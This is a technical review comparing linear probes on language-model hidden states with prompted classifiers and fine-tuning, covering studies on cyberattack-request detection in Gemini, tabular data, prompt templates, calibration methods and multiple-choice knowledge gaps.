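Google DeepMind has tested probes in a commercial product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini is not a small model, so the study can't show what small models can do, but it carefully compares probes with prompted classifiers, including on inputs unlike the training data.

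Kramár and colleagues combined the errors on nine test sets into one weighted figure. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | False alarms on very long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.0% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.2% | 13% | 0.2% |
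| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.7% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 2.6% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.2% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.6% | 2% | 13.6% |

Prompted Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than any of the probes. The chosen probe comes close, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It costs so little because Gemini already computes the hidden states to answer the user. Someone who runs a small model only to classify texts has to pay for that computation and won't save as much.

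A probe and a prompted model can also be combined. If the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% to Flash, the error is lower than for either alone. With different cut-offs for which cases count as uncertain, the pair still has a lower error than Flash alone and costs about a fiftieth as much. The margins of error are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

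Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, such as very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. All but one of the probes had been trained on much shorter prompts. The simplest linear probe averages its scores across all tokens, so one harmful request among that much code barely changes the result, and the probe missed 99% of the attacks. Using the highest moving average instead catches nearly all of them, but a short stretch of harmless code is enough to trigger a false alarm.

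The chosen probe largely avoids both problems. It first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, so it is not a linear probe. It then computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Probes can become less accurate even when the test examples simply come from different authors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. Their AUC, the chance that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the collection that supplied the training examples, and between 0.67 and 0.84 on a collection by other authors. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC of a classifier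 that used only the words of the request fell less, from 0.73 to 0.64, but was still lower than that of all four probes.

### Tables

Hidden states are less useful for data in tables. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) wrote each row as text, such as "Feature A: 1.2, Feature B: 3.4", and turned it into a vector with a Llama model further trained on tables. Instead of a linear probe, they used a weighted vote in which labelled rows count for more if their vectors are close to the new row's.

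On 11 two-class datasets with plenty of text in the columns, the vote reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 57% with 16 labelled rows, against 54% for TabPFN, a model built for tables. Guessing would give 50%, so neither result is much use. With 512 rows, TabPFN was ahead, 64% to 61%. On 28 more general datasets, many of them mostly numbers, TabPFN led 70% to 60% with only 32 rows.

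Prompting is a strong alternative here because it needs no labelled rows. In *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), prompted Qwen3 14B reached an AUC of 0.71 on 32 datasets, and a newer version of TabPFN reached 0.75 with 16 labelled rows. For a table with only a few labelled rows, a prompt or a specialised model looks like a better starting point than hidden states.

### Fine-tuning and non-linear probes

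Instead of training a probe, one could use the same labels to fine-tune a small model. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on RoBERTa-large, an older 355-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. Besides full fine-tuning, the paper tests LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains the model to fill a blank in the prompt with a word for the right class. The table gives mean accuracy on 11 datasets.

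| Method | 64 labels | 128 labels | 512 labels | About 8,000 labels or all available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a task prompt | 86.5% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 92.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 87.8% | 90.7% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| LoRA | 88.4% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 94.6% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 91.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The probe trails every form of fine-tuning on average. With 64 labels, it is only 1.3 points behind full fine-tuning and does better on five of the 11 datasets, all five made up of short texts. Fine-tuning is clearly better on long reviews and news articles. Prompt-based fine-tuning is the strongest method in every column, and with 64 labels it beats the probe by more than five points.

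These figures overstate how well all the methods work with few labels, because each one used up to 1,024 more labelled texts to choose its settings. The extra texts probably help fine-tuning most, since its results vary so much on small samples. With 64 labels, full fine-tuning averaged 82% on a dataset of questions, with a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. Li and colleagues had no such extra labels. When they fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on DeepSeek's high-or-low scores, its mean F1 score was 45, the same score it would get by labelling every answer low.

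Fine-tuning gave mixed results on the patents. Adding LoRA to the 8B model raised its score from 0.833 to 0.871 on the 14 categories but lowered it from 0.865 to 0.848 on the five categories. ModernBERT, a fine-tuned model with 149 million parameters, scored 0.806 on the 14 categories and 0.852 on the five. It also processed more than 100 times as many patents per second as an 8B Llama classifier. A small fine-tuned model may therefore be more practical for someone with 1,500 labels and a lot of text to sort.

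Non-linear classifiers on fixed hidden states can help, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the non-linearity. Uddin and colleagues built a system that reads RoBERTa through 17 different inputs and chooses among 113 classifiers, some of them non-linear. With 512 labels it reached 93.8%, matching prompt-based fine-tuning. Logistic regression on many of the same hidden states reached 92.5%, so most of the improvement over the single-prompt probe came from using more of the model's hidden states. On one of their grading tasks, Li and colleagues found that logistic regression did better than random forests and small neural networks.

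### When a probe is the better choice

The choice of method depends most on the number of labels. With fewer than about ten per class, a prompted large model is usually the safer choice. A probe is most useful with between a few dozen labels and a few hundred. Beyond that, fine-tuning a small model becomes more attractive, particularly for long texts.

A probe does well if the labels follow a convention that is easy to show in examples but hard to describe, as with clickbait. It does worse if the labels depend on a long set of rules, as in the central banking task, or if future texts differ from the training texts. In those cases, a large model with the rules in its prompt may do better.

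Similar classes are harder for a probe to separate than numerous ones. With 512 labeled examples, Uddin and colleagues' single-prompt probe classified encyclopedia entries into 14 types with 98% accuracy, but it correctly predicted the one-to-five star rating of Yelp reviews only 61% of the time.

Cost is a weaker reason to use a probe than it was in 2023. At the prices in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), processing a million texts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $100 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and $1,000 with Claude Haiku 4.5, plus a small charge for the output. An 8B Llama classifier on Yousefiramandi and Cooney's single graphics card would need about two weeks to classify a million patents. A probe saves a lot of money only if the model is already processing the texts for another purpose, as Gemini is.

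An organisation that runs a model locally to keep its documents private can either prompt the model or train a probe on it. It should therefore compare the probe with prompting the same model, and with prompting the best open model its hardware can run.

A probe suits work that lasts years because it gives the same text the same label every time, as long as the organisation keeps its copy of the model. Some commercial models can give the same text different labels from one day to the next. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, for example, always generate text with some randomness that users can't switch off. The texts to be classified will still change over the years, so the organisation should label a fresh sample from time to time and retrain the probe if its accuracy has dropped.

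## What do instructions and examples in the prompt add?

Instructions can make a probe much more accurate when labels are scarce. In two tasks that Buckmann and Hill examined closely, a probe trained on few examples was 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate when the prompt contained little or no instruction. Adding labelled examples to the prompt helps less reliably. It raised accuracy considerably on GPT-J, an older model, but rarely did so on Llama 2.

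### Why the surrounding words matter

If the prompt is only the review "very interesting.", almost anything could come next, and the reviewer's opinion is only one of many things that help to predict the next token. If "Sentiment:" follows the review, the next token is probably a word like "positive" or "negative", so the hidden state at the colon should contain more information about the opinion than the hidden state at the full stop.

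The position of the added words matters too. Words before a text can change the hidden state of every token in it, while words after it can only gather information from the text into their own hidden states, through attention. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, point out that clues to a property such as sentiment may be spread over many tokens. The model can use these clues in its answer only if attention collects them in the last token, and a question at the end adds tokens where attention can do this.

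### Templates and examples on GPT-J

Cho and colleagues measured the effect on 11 tasks, including sentiment, news topics, grammar and the relation between two sentences. They trained probes on three kinds of input: the raw text, the text in a short template, and the text in a template preceded by one labelled example per class. For comparison, they tested in-context learning, with all the available labelled examples in the prompt.

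The table shows mean accuracy on the 11 tasks. The probe is a single-layer perceptron, a linear classifier of the same form as logistic regression. It was the best of the five classifiers tested.

| Method | 4 labels per class | 8 labels per class | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, raw text | 54.0% | 59.4% | 81.3% |
| Probe, template | 59.5% | 64.6% | 84.3% |
| Probe, template and one example per class | 69.1% | 70.3% | 84.6% |
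| In-context learning | 63.2% | 63.9% | – |
| Fine-tuning | – | – | 87.9% |

With four labels per class, the template adds about 6 points and the examples add almost 10 more, which puts the probe ahead of in-context learning. That lead depends on the classifier, since logistic regression on the same hidden states only matches in-context learning, rising from 54% to 58% with the template and to 63% with the examples.

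Cho and colleagues chose the most typical training text of each class as its example. They computed the average hidden state of the class, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how widely the class's hidden states spread in each direction. They then picked the text whose hidden state *x* had the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the average:

(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

This distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the class varies a lot. With only four texts per class and thousands of dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so the formula can't work as printed and needs some simplification.

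When labels were scarce, they also shuffled the order of the examples in the prompt during training, so that each labelled text yielded several slightly different hidden states to train on. Two classes allow two orders, and four classes allow 24.

The choice of examples can greatly affect accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 85% with the best pair of examples and 55% with the worst. The worst pair included the fragment ", incoherence and sub-sophomoric" with the label "positive". Cho and colleagues suspect the wrong label caused the poor result, but they did not test the pair with the label corrected.

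### Where in-context learning stayed ahead

The results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With four labels per class, in-context learning was ahead on six of the 11 tasks, and its largest leads were on sentiment tasks.

| Task | Probe, raw text | Probe, template | Probe, template and examples | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50% | 64% | 77% | 92% |
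| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 66% | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| News topics | 68% | 74% | 81% | 82% |
| Question types | 67% | 68% | 72% | 64% |
| Stance on atheism | 59% | 57% | 71% | 23% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 49% | 59% | 69% | 38% |

On SST-2, the probe on raw text does no better than guessing. GPT-J can evidently judge sentiment well, since it is right 92% of the time with the same eight labelled sentences in its prompt. But eight sentences are too few for a probe to find the relevant direction in the hidden states, even when the prompt includes a template and examples.

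The probe's higher overall average comes from atheism and CoLA, where in-context learning does worse than guessing. Without these two tasks, in-context learning would lead by 1.6 points. A classifier that always gave the more common answer would do as well as the probe on both tasks, because about 73% of the atheism test tweets are against atheism and about 69% of the CoLA test sentences are grammatical.

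Prompts helped least on tasks that compare two sentences. In MNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would give 33% accuracy, and the probe's accuracy rose only from 36% on raw text to 39% with a template and examples. GPT-J's own answers were right 36% of the time, so its last hidden state may have contained little information about the answer.

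### When labels are plentiful

With all the training data, which ranged from 461 texts to almost 393,000, the template still adds 3 points on average, narrowing the gap to fine-tuning from about 7 points to 4. On question types, the probe with a template matches fine-tuning at about 97%. Most of the remaining gap comes from tasks with two sentences. On MNLI, the template raises the probe from 71% to 77%, but fine-tuning reaches 87%.

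Examples in the prompt add almost nothing at this stage and make every prompt longer. They are impractical for tasks with many classes. Cho and colleagues could not use them on CLINC, a set of digital assistant requests sorted into 150 classes, because one example per class made the prompt too long. A template alone raised logistic regression from 93% to 96% on that task.

Cho and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters. With four labels per class, adding a template and examples raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 46% to 70% on news topics, but only from 52% to 58% on SST-2. They conclude that smaller models benefit less, which makes sense because a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has.

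### How complete the instructions have to be

Buckmann and Hill gave fuller instructions than Cho and colleagues did. To see how much the instructions helped, Buckmann and Hill also trained probes on Llama 2 7B with only the text itself as the prompt. These probes were less accurate on most tasks than with the instructions.

Given enough labels, the probe overtook GPT-4 on 13 of the 17 tasks with full instructions in the prompt, but on only eight without them. Removing the instructions also increased the number of labels it needed to overtake GPT-4, from 25 to 75 per class on the legal questions about money, from 20 to 83 on the abortion tweets, and from two to five on clickbait.

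Spam was the only task on which the probe needed fewer labels without instructions (100 per class) than with them (125). Much YouTube spam has obvious features, such as links and requests to subscribe, so a model may not need a question in the prompt to detect them. Some probes for safety classification also work well without a task prompt.

Buckmann and Hill then varied the wording for the financial news and the emotion tweets. For the financial news, the versions included:

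- the full prompt, with an introduction, a question and lettered answers
- the same question without the letters, with or without the introduction
- the question "What is the sentiment of the sentence?", with no list of answers
- only the words "Sentiment of" in front of the sentence
- no instructions, with or without a meaningless string, "X9asd7bV", after the sentence.

At small sample sizes, the prompts with minimal or no instructions were 10 to 20 points less accurate than the others, which were all within about 5 points of one another. Polishing the wording therefore gains little, as long as the prompt contains a proper question.

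The results for the weakest prompts fit the last-token explanation. "Sentiment of" names the task but comes before the sentence, so the prompt still ends with the sentence itself and not at a point where an answer should follow. It is also much shorter than the other instructions, which may be another reason it did badly. The meaningless string adds tokens after the sentence, but they give the model no reason to predict a sentiment, so extra tokens alone are evidently not enough.

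Instructions did not help the two embedding models and often made their probes less accurate. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions. Developers usually train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, not to predict an answer. Adding the same long question to every text may make their vectors more alike.

In Llama 2, instructions also concentrate the variation between hidden states in fewer directions, which may be one reason a few labels are enough.

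### Examples in the prompt or in the training set

Buckmann and Hill compared in-context learning with a probe on six datasets, giving each method two, three or five labelled texts per class. The probe's prompts contained instructions but no examples.

Examples in the prompt made Llama 2's own answers substantially more accurate on four of the six datasets, but in-context learning was consistently better than the probe on only two. On both, its accuracy seemed to have levelled off by five examples per class, so a probe trained on more labels would probably overtake it.

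The probe also takes less compute to run. With three classes and five examples of each, a prompt is about 15 times as long as one without examples, and the model has to process all of it for every new text. A probe uses its examples only in training, so they add no compute when it classifies a new text.

Buckmann and Hill also trained probes on hidden states from prompts that contained both instructions and examples. Adding the examples rarely improved accuracy at any number of labels, whereas it gained Cho and colleagues almost 10 points. The difference in their prompts is a plausible reason. A template like "Review: … Sentiment:" does not list the possible answers, so an example of each class adds information that Buckmann and Hill's instructions already contain. Llama 2 is also a newer and stronger model than GPT-J, so examples may matter less for identifying the task.

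Examples seem to help the model's own answer more than they help a probe. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without eight examples on six datasets. In Llama 2 70B, the examples raised the accuracy of the model's own answers by about 80 points but hardly changed the accuracy of a logistic classifier on the hidden states. The classes were already almost as easy to separate without the examples, but not along the label-token directions that the model uses for its answer.

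The 80-point gain overstates how much the model's judgement improved. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Their prompts without examples ended in words like "Sentiment:" and did not list the allowed labels, so the model could be marked wrong just for continuing with another word. Buckmann and Hill avoid this by comparing only the allowed answers.

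*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) describes another way to combine examples with a trained classifier. The method takes hidden states from prompts with examples and gives each new text the label of the class whose average hidden state is nearest. Across six models and ten datasets, it beat methods based on the probabilities of the label tokens by about 20% to 50%. So even when the prompt contains examples, the hidden states may contain a good deal of information that the model's own answer doesn't reflect.

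Kirsanov and colleagues found that examples do change how easily the classes separate, at least by a more sensitive measure than accuracy. They used hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B to calculate how many dimensions a linear classifier needs to separate each class from the others. Fewer dimensions mean better separation. Instructions improved the separation at the last token, and examples improved it further, even when there were so few examples that the model's own answers were less accurate than with instructions.

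Better separation of this kind could make a probe easier to train without raising its final accuracy. That would fit Cho and colleagues' results, where examples in the prompt added almost 10 points with four labels per class and nearly nothing with full training sets.

Kirsanov and colleagues also varied the five examples in the prompt. The accuracy of the model's own answers ranged from below 10% to about 60%, while the separation of the classes hardly changed. A probe on a model like Llama 3.1 may therefore be less sensitive to the choice of examples than the probe on GPT-J was, but Kirsanov and colleagues did not train probes to check this.

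### A study that found no consistent benefit

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested whether a question about sentiment helps a sentiment probe more than an unrelated question does, and found no consistent pattern. The sentiment question should help more if instructions work by directing the model to the right task.

Researchers wrote five prompts for each of four tasks, which were detecting toxic comments, classifying sentiment, classifying topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also made five prompts from random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?". They tested both kinds on eight datasets with BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, and GPT-2, which generates text.

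The table shows some results for probes on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over all tokens. The scores for toxic comments are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| Dataset and model | No prompt | Random words | Toxicity prompts | Sentiment prompts | Topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| Toxic comments, GPT-2 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.8 |
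| Film reviews, BERT | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 90.7 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| News topics, BERT | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

No prompt in the table changes a score by as much as one point. Many of the differences are statistically significant because the test sets are large, but they follow no clear pattern. Sentiment prompts score highest with BERT on film reviews, by 0.2 points, but all the prompts make RoBERTa slightly worse on the same reviews. Random words sometimes help as much as a relevant question.

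### Why the results differ

These findings don't refute the earlier ones, because the experiments differ in several ways that could each reduce the effect of a prompt.

The position of the instructions probably matters. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy put almost all of them before the text, as in "Check for toxicity:" followed by the comment. For GPT-2, this means the prompt doesn't end with a question or cue for an answer. Order matters less for BERT and RoBERTa, where each token's representation can depend on the words on both sides of it.

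They also averaged over all tokens in most of their tests, whereas Buckmann and Hill used only the last one. Kirsanov and colleagues compared both options in Llama 3.1 8B. Instructions hardly changed how well the classes separated in the average over the sentence's tokens, but clearly improved the separation at the last token from about the eighth of 32 layers onwards. Their prompts ended in "Category:" with or without instructions, so the improvement came from the task description and the list of categories.

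Including the instruction's own tokens in the average could also dilute the information about the text. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy left those tokens out with BERT, and the results barely changed. They also tried BERT's special first token, which can draw on the whole input. Prompts had a somewhat larger effect there, up to 1.6 points on toxic comments, but the sentiment prompts still did better than the toxicity prompts. Averaging therefore can't be the only explanation.

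The size of the training sets may explain some of the difference. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy used full training sets, with 25,000 film reviews and 160,000 comments for toxicity classification. In Cho and colleagues' results, prompts matter much less with that many labels. But their template still added 3 points on GPT-J with full training sets, far more than most of the changes in the table.

The models are probably another reason. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and the versions in this study have at most a few hundred million parameters. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy suggest that these models may have had too little training to benefit from prompts, or may have needed further training to follow instructions.

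The lack of further training is the less likely explanation, because prompts helped both GPT-J and the version of Llama 3.1 that Kirsanov and colleagues used, and neither had such training. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) also reports that a linear probe could identify the kind of task an instruction described with over 98% accuracy, both in models with this training and in models without it.

No experiment has separately varied the position of the prompt, the choice of tokens, the number of labels and the model, so it is unclear how much each contributes. For a probe on a recent generative model, the evidence favours putting a complete question after the text and using the last token.

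### Whether the question has to match the task

Neither Cho and colleagues nor Buckmann and Hill tested instructions for the wrong task, so their results can't show how much the relevance of the instructions matters. Kirsanov and colleagues did test relevance, but with examples instead of instructions. They used 1,000 sentences written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each labeled for sentiment, topic and intent (such as sarcastic or literal). This let them put examples of one task into the prompt and measure how well the hidden states separated the classes of another.

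Examples of an unrelated task also improved the separation in the average over the sentence's tokens, though less than relevant examples did. Similar sentences in the prompt seem to help the model process a new one, whatever their labels are about. This could partly explain why relevance made so little difference in Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's averages, although their prompts contained no examples.

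At the last token, examples of an unrelated task helped in the earlier layers but hurt in the final ones. The more of these examples the prompt contained, the worse the final layers separated the classes of the task being probed. As the model prepares its answer, it apparently loses some of the information that the answer doesn't require.

A hidden state from the end of a sentiment prompt may be a poor input for a topic probe, particularly if it comes from the final layer, as in Buckmann and Hill's method. When the same text needs several labels, running the model once for each task with a separate prompt is safer, but it multiplies the computing time.

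## Why can a probe beat the same model's own answer?

A probe can beat the model's own answer because it can use the whole hidden state and learns from labelled examples. In a yes-or-no task, the model's answer depends on only two logits, while a probe on Llama 2 7B can use all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state. It is hard to tell how much of the probe's lead comes from this extra information and how much from the labels.

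### The answer is a fixed linear classifier

Write *e*₊ and *e*₋ for the fixed vectors that the model's output step uses to score "Yes" and "No". The model answers "Yes" when *h*·*e*₊ is larger than *h*·*e*₋, which is the same as

*h*·(*e*₊ − *e*₋) > 0

This is the probe's formula with the weights set to *e*₊ − *e*₋ and the intercept set to zero. The model's own answer is therefore one of the classifiers that a probe could learn, so the best linear classifier is at least as accurate as it is. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this in which the two accuracies are equal if *e*₊ − *e*₋ points in the direction that best separates the classes and no other token scores higher than both labels.

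A trained probe learns its weights from a limited sample, so it is not the best possible classifier. Even with 100 labels, it can be less accurate than the model's own answers. In Buckmann and Hill's results, a probe on Llama 2 13B was right on 96% of the legal questions about work, while the model's own answers were right on 97%.

### A misplaced boundary and missing evidence

Buckmann and Hill split the probe's log-odds into parts that show where its advantage can come from. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, any list of weights *a* equals *a*₊*e*₊ + *a*₋*e*₋ + *r*, where *r* is at right angles to both label-token vectors. If *l*₊ and *l*₋ are the logits of "Yes" and "No" and *c* is a constant, the log-odds are

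(*l*₊ − *l*₋) + [(*a*₊ − 1)*l*₊ + (*a*₋ + 1)*l*₋ + *c*] + [*r*·*h* + *a*₀ − *c*]

The difference *l*₊ − *l*₋ gives the model's own answer. The first bracket uses the same two logits to correct the position and tilt of the boundary, so PLR-L, which is trained only on logits, can learn this correction. The last bracket adds evidence from directions that don't affect either logit. These directions span 4,094 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2 7B, and only PLR-E, the probe on the full hidden state, can use them.

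A made-up example shows the difference. Each text has two numbers, where the first is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit and the second measures something else in the hidden state.

| True label | Yes minus No logit | Second number | Model's answer | Answer with threshold at 0.35 | Probe on the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | 0.5 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
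| No | 1.5 | −0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | 0.2 | −1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| **Accuracy** | | | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The model answers "Yes" every time because all four logit differences are positive. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.35 corrects one mistake. No threshold can correct both, because the negative text at 1.5 lies between the positive ones at 0.5 and 2.0. The second number separates the classes perfectly, but the model's answer ignores it. (The real PLR-L is a little more flexible than a moved threshold, since it can weight the two logits separately.)

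Buckmann and Hill found signs of both problems in Llama 2. With enough labels, PLR-L was always more accurate than the model's own answers, so the original boundary was not in the best place. On some tasks the improvement was very small, which means the boundary was already nearly right. PLR-E was more accurate than PLR-L, and its accuracy rose quickly with the first labels. They conclude that the hidden states contain features that separate the classes well but either don't reach the answer logits or are obscured there by other variation.

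The formula can't show how much each problem lowers accuracy. PLR-L and PLR-E are fitted separately, and if the extra evidence is correlated with the logits, PLR-E will weight the logits differently from PLR-L. Comparing the two probes' accuracy on new texts measures how much the extra evidence contributes.

Useful evidence lies outside the label-token directions, which is unsurprising because the model uses its last hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary. After a harsh review, for instance, that state may raise the scores of "terrible" and "boring" as well as "negative", and each of these words has its own direction.

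### Calibrating the answer tokens

On the financial news and the atheism tweets, Llama 2 7B's own answers were less accurate than picking one of the three answers at random, which suggests that the model tends to give certain answers whatever the text.

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) describes several ways to correct such a bias without labelling more texts. One of them, contextual calibration, replaces the text in the prompt with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer. It then divides the probabilities for real texts by these values. For example, if "Yes" gets 0.8 and "No" gets 0.2 with the placeholder, and they get 0.7 and 0.3 with a real text, dividing gives 0.875 for "Yes" and 1.5 for "No", so the corrected answer is "No". Domain-context calibration does the same with random text of average length in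 place of "N/A".

Batch calibration uses real texts instead. It subtracts each answer's average probability across a batch of them.

"Calibration" usually means making a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) points out that bias corrections of this kind aim to improve accuracy instead, and need a new estimate for each task.

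With two classes, all three methods only move the threshold. If *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities that the placeholder gives, contextual calibration answers "Yes" when

*l*₊ − *l*₋ > ln(*q*₊/*q*₋)

In the example, the threshold moves from 0 to ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Contextual calibration can only shift the boundary, because dividing probabilities after the softmax step only adds a constant to each logit. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* describes it as rotating the boundary too, which can't be right. With only a shift, calibration could get at most 75% on the four texts above.

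### Choosing the nearest class average

The nearest-average method from *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, called Hidden Calibration, ignores the answer tokens altogether. In the main experiments, it computes each class average from 16 labelled texts. If the two averages are *μ*₊ and *μ*₋, a hidden state is closer to *μ*₊ when

*h*·(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) > (‖*μ*₊‖² − ‖*μ*₋‖²)/2

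This is another linear classifier. Its weights point from one class average to the other, so it needs no training beyond computing the averages.

The six models range in size from GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, to a Llama 2 model with 34 billion. The reported gains of 20% to 50% are relative improvements, not percentage points. The table gives macro F1 scores (%) for GPT-2 XL with no examples in the prompt and Llama 3 with four.

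| Method | GPT-2 XL, mean of ten datasets | Llama 3 8B, six question types |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 23 | 17 |
| Contextual calibration | 28 | 18 |
| Domain-context calibration | 34 | 19 |
| Batch calibration | 41 | 20 |
| Nearest average, probabilities of all tokens | 42 | 46 |
| Nearest average, hidden states | 49 | 72 |

Hidden Calibration has the best average, but on GPT-2 XL it is best on only six of the ten datasets. Its largest lead is on news topics, where it scores 82 and the next-best method scores 53. On film reviews it scores 60, behind domain-context calibration at 67. On a separate hate-speech dataset, in which 87% of the texts belong to one class, it does worse than the model's own answers for three of the six models.

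Another experiment showed that a misplaced threshold explains only part of the gap. It placed the texts of two classes along the direction that each method uses and measured how much the two distributions overlap. When the classes are equally common, even the best threshold has an error rate of at least half the overlap, so an overlap of 0.6 means an error rate of at least 30%. The overlap was consistently high for the methods based on answer tokens and much lower for Hidden Calibration.

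The best direction also depends on the dataset. For OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, class averages from restaurant reviews and laptop reviews each worked fairly well on the other set, improving on the model's own answers by 21 and 29 points. Averages from the same dataset improved on them by 37 and 39 points. Swapping averages between these reviews and financial news or tweets gained less than 10 points and sometimes lowered the score. All four datasets use the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The vectors for those words are the same in every task, so they can't match the best directions for all four datasets.

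### Do the scores of all tokens contain less information?

In the table above, the nearest-average method does worse on the probabilities of all tokens than on the hidden states. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* takes this as confirmation that the probabilities are less informative. It also argues that they can't contain more information about the text than the hidden state does, because the model computes them from it. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out that they contain the same amount.

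Write *E* for the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden state. The full list of logits is *l* = *Eh*. In Llama 2 7B, *E* has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If no column is a combination of the others, a condition called full column rank, the hidden state follows exactly from the logits:

*h* = (*E*ᵀ*E*)⁻¹*E*ᵀ*l*

The softmax step loses very little more information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits up to an added constant. Apart from rounding errors, the step loses at most one dimension of the hidden state.

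The lower scores more likely come from how the nearest-average method measures distance. If a token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the vector of probabilities moves by 0.10. If a rare token becomes ten times as likely, rising from 0.0001 to 0.001, the vector moves by only 0.0009. The rare token may be the better clue to the class, but it hardly affects which average is nearest. On a natural-log scale, the rare token's change is the larger of the two, at 2.30 compared with 0.18.

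The number of labels matters too. Logistic regression without a penalty can draw the same boundaries from the logits as from the hidden states, because any weights *w* on the logits are equivalent to weights *E*ᵀ*w* on the hidden state. But 16 labels per class are very few for learning which of the tens of thousands of tokens matter. The experiment shows that the hidden states are easier to use with this method and this many labels. Testing the stronger claim would require comparing classifiers trained on each with far more labels.

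If *E* has full column rank, any change in the last hidden state changes the score of at least one token, so the model's output scores contain the evidence that PLR-E uses. Comparing only the scores for "Yes" and "No" leaves out most of that evidence.

### Correct answers and chosen answers

Multiple-choice questions let researchers study the correct answer and the model's choice separately. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model will choose. The table compares the accuracy (%) of the models' own answers with that of the probe for the correct option, on six of the 11 question sets.

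| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B, own answer | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Qwen 2.5 7B, own answer | Qwen 2.5 7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 80.1 |
| BBQ (age stereotypes) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| BBQ (religious stereotypes) | 67.6 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (science and technology) | 54.7 | 54.9 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
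| MMLU (social sciences) | 74.0 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 79.0 |

In Park and colleagues' results, the probes outperform the models mainly on TruthfulQA, BBQ and, by smaller margins, the reasoning tasks, although the paper says they do so consistently. On four of the five factual-knowledge sets, the difference is usually less than half a point, and the probe is sometimes slightly worse. So a probe doesn't always beat the model's own answer, even with thousands of training items.

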